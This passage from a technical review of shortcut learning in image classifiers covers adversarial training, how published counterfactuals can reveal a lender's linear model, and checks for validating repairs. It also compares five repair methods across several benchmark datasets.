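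This evidence is indirect, since these studies didn't ask people to interpret counterfactuals. Also, a readable change that flips a robust model's prediction doesn't show what the original model relied on, because adversarial training may have removed the feature an auditor was looking for.

### Does resistance to small changes remove shortcuts?

Adversarial training can make a model drop features that a small change could reverse. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) trained small artificial models on data in which the researchers knew which features these were. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those features in every setting, even where an ordinarily trained model had room for all features and dropped none. A shortcut such as a faint trace left by a hospital's scanner is this kind of feature, so adversarial training might well remove it.

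Some evidence also suggests that adversarial training makes matters worse. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a study in which it increased reliance on shortcut features, particularly when the perturbations were too small to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Wang and colleagues build on a similar earlier finding that adversarial training can make a model less robust to shifts in the data.

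Adversarial training can make a classifier rely on the background instead of the animal. Suppose a classifier must tell wolves from huskies using two measurements. The animal's appearance measures +1 for wolves and −1 for huskies and is always right. The background measures +4 for snow and −4 for grass and matches the label in 95% of photographs. An attacker who can change each measurement by up to 1.5 can turn a wolf's +1 into −0.5, so appearance no longer identifies the animal. The same change lowers the measurement for snow only from +4 to +2.5, which still indicates snow. Under this attack, a classifier that relies on appearance fails, while one that relies on the background is right 95% of the time. Adversarial training therefore favours the background, although ordinary training could have used appearance and made no mistakes on unaltered photographs.

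If the background measured ±1 and the animal's appearance ±4, the same training would remove the shortcut. The result depends on which feature the allowed change can reverse. A change of eight colour levels can hide a faint watermark but can't turn a snowfield into a meadow. For shortcuts that cover much of an image, a developer needs examples that break the link between the shortcut and the label, such as photographs of wolves on grass or counterfactuals that a teacher has judged. Adversarial training can't replace these examples, and the developer should measure its effect on each group separately.

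### What published counterfactuals reveal

Each flip point shows where part of the model's decision boundary is, so outsiders who collect enough of them can build a copy of the model. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) analysed how many flip points are needed to copy linear models, including logistic regression.

How many counterfactuals an applicant needs to work out the lender's whole rule depends on the distance measure. If the lender uses straight-line distance, one exact counterfactual is enough. In the loan model, the applicant at (0, 0) would learn that the closest approved point is (2.4, 3.2). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the boundary passes through (2.4, 3.2) and is perpendicular to the direction (3, 4). The only such line is 3x + 4y = 20.

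If the lender minimises the sum of absolute changes instead, the applicant receives (0, 5). Many lines through that point would give the same answer, so the applicant learns only that the point is on the boundary and that y counts for at least as much as x. For this type of measure, the number of counterfactuals needed grows in proportion to the number of features. That number doubles if the lender discloses robust counterfactuals, which stay valid when the applicant's data change slightly.

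Counterfactuals disclose the internal workings of a linear model when distance is measured in a straight line, although Wachter and colleagues recommended them partly because they would keep a model's workings private. Linear models are common in banking, where regulation favours models that people can understand.

The result assumes exact answers and features that can take any value. Real letters to applicants contain rounded amounts and whole numbers, so each one reveals less. For more complex models, Otto and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed decision trees exactly and other work that trained approximate copies of various models, but for many types nobody has worked out how many counterfactuals a full copy requires.

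A lender can reduce the risk without refusing explanations. Minimising the sum of absolute changes and adding a small safety margin both slow copying and give applicants shorter, more dependable advice. The lender should avoid presenting a real customer's record as the counterfactual, because that exposes someone else's data. It can also limit bulk automated requests, since a person contesting a refusal needs only one explanation. A simple model still won't stay secret for long if many applicants pool their letters, so it is safer to rely on features that applicants can't easily fake than on secrecy to stop people from gaming the rule.

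## Checking that the repair worked

Validation data with the same bias as the training data can hide both a classifier's fault and a failed repair. Delzer and Bender trained a network on the Square images, where the task is to tell whether a small square is dark or bright. In the training and validation images, the background's brightness matched the square's 98% of the time. The network classified 97.5% of the 200 validation images correctly. On test images split equally among the four combinations of square and background brightness, its accuracy averaged 51.1% across the combinations and was 1.8% on the worst one.

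Only four of the 200 validation images broke the pattern, two of each kind. The published figures are possible only if the network misclassified all four and one of the other 196. A developer who looks only at the total of five mistakes in 200 images would not see that four of them were on the images that broke the pattern.

Splitting the validation set into groups exposes the fault, but four images are too few to show whether a repair has fixed it. A repaired model that is right on half of the images in each rare group has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If a developer tries 20 settings that each produce a model this accurate, and the models' errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one model gets all four right.

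### Five checks

A developer can check a repair in this order:

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Recompute flips on data that the repair didn't use. | Small changes to the shortcut feature still flip predictions. |
| 2. Measure accuracy in every group, before and after. | The average rises while some group gets worse. |
| 3. Test features that the repair wasn't meant to affect. | A legitimate feature has lost influence, or another shortcut now causes more errors. |
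| 4. Test on data from another source. | Accuracy drops sharply, for example at a new hospital. |
| 5. Repeat the repair with new random seeds. | The gain is no larger than the differences between runs. |

The first check needs unused data because retraining moves the boundary most near the examples it was given, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found.

Changing one feature at a time and counting flips can also miss a shortcut. Suppose a model adds 1 to its score for each "cat" cue and subtracts 1 for each "dog" cue. An image with eight "cat" cues scores 8. Reversing one cue lowers the score only to 6, so the prediction stays "cat" even though the model uses that cue.

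In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) planted eight shortcuts, such as a coloured border, in pictures of cats and dogs. In three of five runs, counting flipped predictions revealed none of them. Measuring how far each edit moved the classifier's raw score, before conversion to a probability, revealed all eight.

Almost any large edit changes raw scores a little, so they need a fair comparison. Alavi first compared edits of suspected shortcuts with harmless edits such as slight crops, and the test raised false alarms for 10 of 30 irrelevant edits and 9 of 28 shortcuts that retraining had already fixed. There were no false alarms when the comparison was a harmless edit of the same kind, such as swapping one water background for another.

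The first check can also give an upper limit on the error rate. A model can misclassify an edited image only if it misclassified the original or if the edit changed its prediction. The error rate on edited images is therefore at most the error rate on originals plus the share of predictions that the edits change. Some edits alter the object by accident, so people inspect a sample to estimate how many leave it intact. Alavi's formula divides the share of changed predictions by the share of intact edits. If a model misclassifies 2% of originals, the edits change 4% of its predictions, and at least 94% of the edits leave the object intact, the limit is 2% + 4%/0.94, or about 6.3%, plus an allowance for sample size.

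On photographs of birds, Alavi's limits were 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured rates were 1.6% to 1.8%. The limit covers only the kinds of edit tested. It is valid only if the data and the inspected sample were not used to find the shortcuts, and if the program that accepts or rejects edits does not favour some kinds of image.

### When one repair exposes another shortcut

Average accuracy across groups can rise even when accuracy for the worst group falls. One repair in Delzer and Bender's comparison raised a smile detector's average group accuracy from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered its worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%. Similarly, with one text repair, a classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments than with the alternatives but missed more toxic ones.

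Repairing one shortcut can also lower accuracy where a different shortcut misleads the model. Suppose a bird classifier gives the bird itself 1 point, the background 2 points and a watermark 2 points. Cues that point to the correct class count as positive and misleading ones as negative, and the prediction is correct if the total is positive:

| Photograph | No repair | Background ignored | Both shortcuts ignored |
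|---|---|---|---|
| All cues agree | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Only the background misleads | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both mislead | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Before the repair, the bird and the background together outweighed the misleading watermark in those photographs. After the repair, the model no longer uses the background and misclassifies them, even though the repair did exactly what the developer wanted. Alavi proves that a simple linear model adds up the evidence from each feature in this way, and that its worst-group accuracy never falls as a repair covers more shortcuts.

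A network trained on real photographs behaved similarly. Training on images with swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Repairing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The third check should therefore include every other shortcut the developer can think of.

The check should also include the feature that defines the class. In another of Alavi's experiments, 5% of the edited training images contained a bird of the wrong class but kept the old label, which lowered worst-group accuracy after the background repair from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi found the cause by replacing only the bird in photographs. The share of these images that the model classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%. A developer can run the same test after any repair, since changing the feature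 that defines the class should change the prediction.

### New sources and new seeds

A classifier that does well on a balanced test set may still do badly on data from another source. Delzer and Bender's training and test images of tissue came from the same two hospitals, so even a perfect result wouldn't show how well the network classifies images from a third.

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes a failure of the fourth check on CT scans from several medical centres. A method that focuses training on the centres with the highest loss reached a mean F1 score of 0.835, compared with 0.804 for ordinary class weighting. But the classifier kept failing at one centre, probably because a different scanner or imaging protocol made its scans unlike those from any other training site. Giving more weight to known groups doesn't help with images unlike any in the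 training data.

The fifth check is to repeat the whole process, including training the original classifier. In their 2026 follow-up, Bender and colleagues did this four times for the blond-hair task with an explainer called DAE. On average, the repairs closed 5.0% of the gap to perfect average group accuracy, with a standard deviation of 13.8 percentage points. With a spread that large, at least one of the four repairs must have made the classifier worse. For the slowest explainers, they ran the blond-hair and tissue tasks only once, because each run took days of computing.

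### Five repair methods on nine dataset versions

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, which retrains on judged counterfactuals, with four other methods:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equally many images from every group.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high.
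- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut. It then adds a layer that gives every image the same value along that direction.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction but leaves the network's structure alone. It retrains with a penalty on how strongly the scores respond to movement along that direction.

These four methods require information about which images contain the shortcut. CFKD doesn't, but it needs a teacher, for which this study used an oracle.

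Four of the datasets came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of both classes, so two groups are rare. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut is evenly split in one class and 98% one-sided in the other, so only one group is rare. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, with as few as 8 and 2 from the smallest group. The fifth dataset, Follicles, was larger and kept its natural proportions. The table shows average and worst group accuracy on test data, in percent:

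| Dataset | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
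| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
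| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy in six of nine cases. Its mean over all nine was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC, 75.2% for P-ClArC, 71.3% for Group DRO, 68.8% for DFR and 64.7% before repair. It ranked first on worst-group accuracy in only four cases.

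On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR had the highest average, 81.8%, but Group DRO looks like the better repair because its average was only 0.8 points lower and its worst-group accuracy was 15 points higher. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why CFKD failed. The edited tissue images looked plausible to them, but judging whether an edit really adds or removes a tumour takes a pathologist.

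The small validation sets also made it hard to choose the best version of each method. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC scored best in validation with the new layer inserted after the network's first layer, but best in testing with it inserted after the sixth. On Follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC reached 76.6%, while a version that differed only in how it calculated the shortcut's direction would have reached 81.1%. RR-ClArC has more settings, and small adjustments to them could change its results drastically.

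### When nobody has labelled the groups

In practice, developers rarely know which images contain the shortcut, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels inferred by spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap for every image and places similar heatmaps close together. If the heatmaps of some smiling faces highlight the mouth and others highlight the watermark, a person can label the second cluster as images where the classifier relies on the shortcut.

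SpRAy was almost perfect on Square but gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions. On symmetric Smiling, it assigned 30 images to the rare group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. On the blond-hair images, it often sorted faces by background colour instead of sex. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures. These could be real shortcuts that nobody had planned, but the researchers had no labels to check them.

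Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most clusters by hand on a two-dimensional map. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge would get the same labels. The table shows the mean of the average group accuracies over the five usable versions:

| Method | True labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
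| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Before repair, the mean was 63.7%. CFKD, which needs no group labels, reached 85.0%.

The losses are modest overall, but some individual results changed a lot. On Follicles, replacing the true labels with inferred ones lowered RR-ClArC's average group accuracy from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no repair. On symmetric Square, it raised accuracy from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the inferred labels were almost identical to the true ones. This seven-point difference is probably mostly chance, so the smaller differences in the table don't mean much.

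Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy apart from labelling by hand, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes two methods that other researchers use. ExMap also clusters heatmaps, while "just train twice" (JTT) takes the rare group to be the images that an early version of the model misclassifies. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists ExMap as needing no group labels and JTT as needing them for the validation data.

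Published results can overstate how well such methods work without group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose the final version of every method by its worst-group accuracy, including methods that had trained without group labels, but a developer who has no group labels can't measure that accuracy.

### How much the comparison proves

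Bender helped invent CFKD, and both researchers co-wrote the October 2025 paper that extended it. They generously gave the competing methods true group labels, but the CFKD oracle they used got its information from balanced data that the other methods were not given.

The setup put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. Outside Follicles, DFR had 32 images, and the network already classified most or all of them correctly, so there was little left to learn from them. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and DFR raised average group accuracy by 10.2 points. The setup may also have disadvantaged Group DRO, because it normally trains a network from the start instead of correcting a finished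 one.

Some figures also differ from those that Bender and colleagues published in October 2025:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follicles, before repair | 65.9% | 72.5% |
| Follicles, DFR | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| Camelyon17 symmetric, DFR | 71.9% | 63.2% |
| Blond symmetric, DFR | 77.5% | 73.1% |

CFKD's result on Follicles is 83.9% in both papers, so its gain is either 18.0 or 11.4 points, depending on which starting value is right. Its lead over DFR shrinks from 10.6 points to 1.2. The Follicles test set has only about 150 images, so a single image in a small group could account for a 1.2-point lead.

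The figures for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical in both papers wherever the datasets overlap, so the April study does not independently replicate those results. Its new evidence on CFKD comes from the four asymmetric versions, and CFKD had the best average on two of them. The 2026 follow-up reports that Group DRO closed 20.8% of the gap on Square, DFR 2.0% and P-ClArC 56.2%, but these are the October 2025 accuracies converted to gains, so they add no independent support either.

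The April study also used one network design and one starting network per dataset version. It measured every group but didn't test on data from another source or repeat the repairs with different random seeds. Delzer and Bender describe the results as practical trends rather than an absolute ranking.

Alavi's study is a more independent comparison, with no authors in common, though it also promotes a method of its own. That method retrains on images in which the suspected shortcut has been changed and the label kept. The edits were either exact, because the researcher could reassemble the image from its parts, or made by an image generator. Worst group accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

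| Dataset | No repair | Group DRO | DFR | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 44.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% | not available | 42.8% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 80.1% | 71.9% | not available | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 40.2% | 44.1% | not available | 46.5% |

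DFR does far better here than in the April study. It had validation images with group labels, and it beat the generated edits on three of the five datasets. Exact edits beat DFR on both datasets where they were possible, so retraining on edited images is sound, but the generator was often too weak. In the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had switched the background to the other type.

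Alavi didn't test CFKD, whose edits follow the classifier's own decision boundary, so these results don't show how it would rank. They suggest that the best method depends on the data. DFR is a good first choice for a developer with plenty of labelled images from the rare groups, because it is simple and usually finishes within a few passes through the data. With only eight images per rare group, DFR has few examples to learn from, and counterfactuals can supply more.
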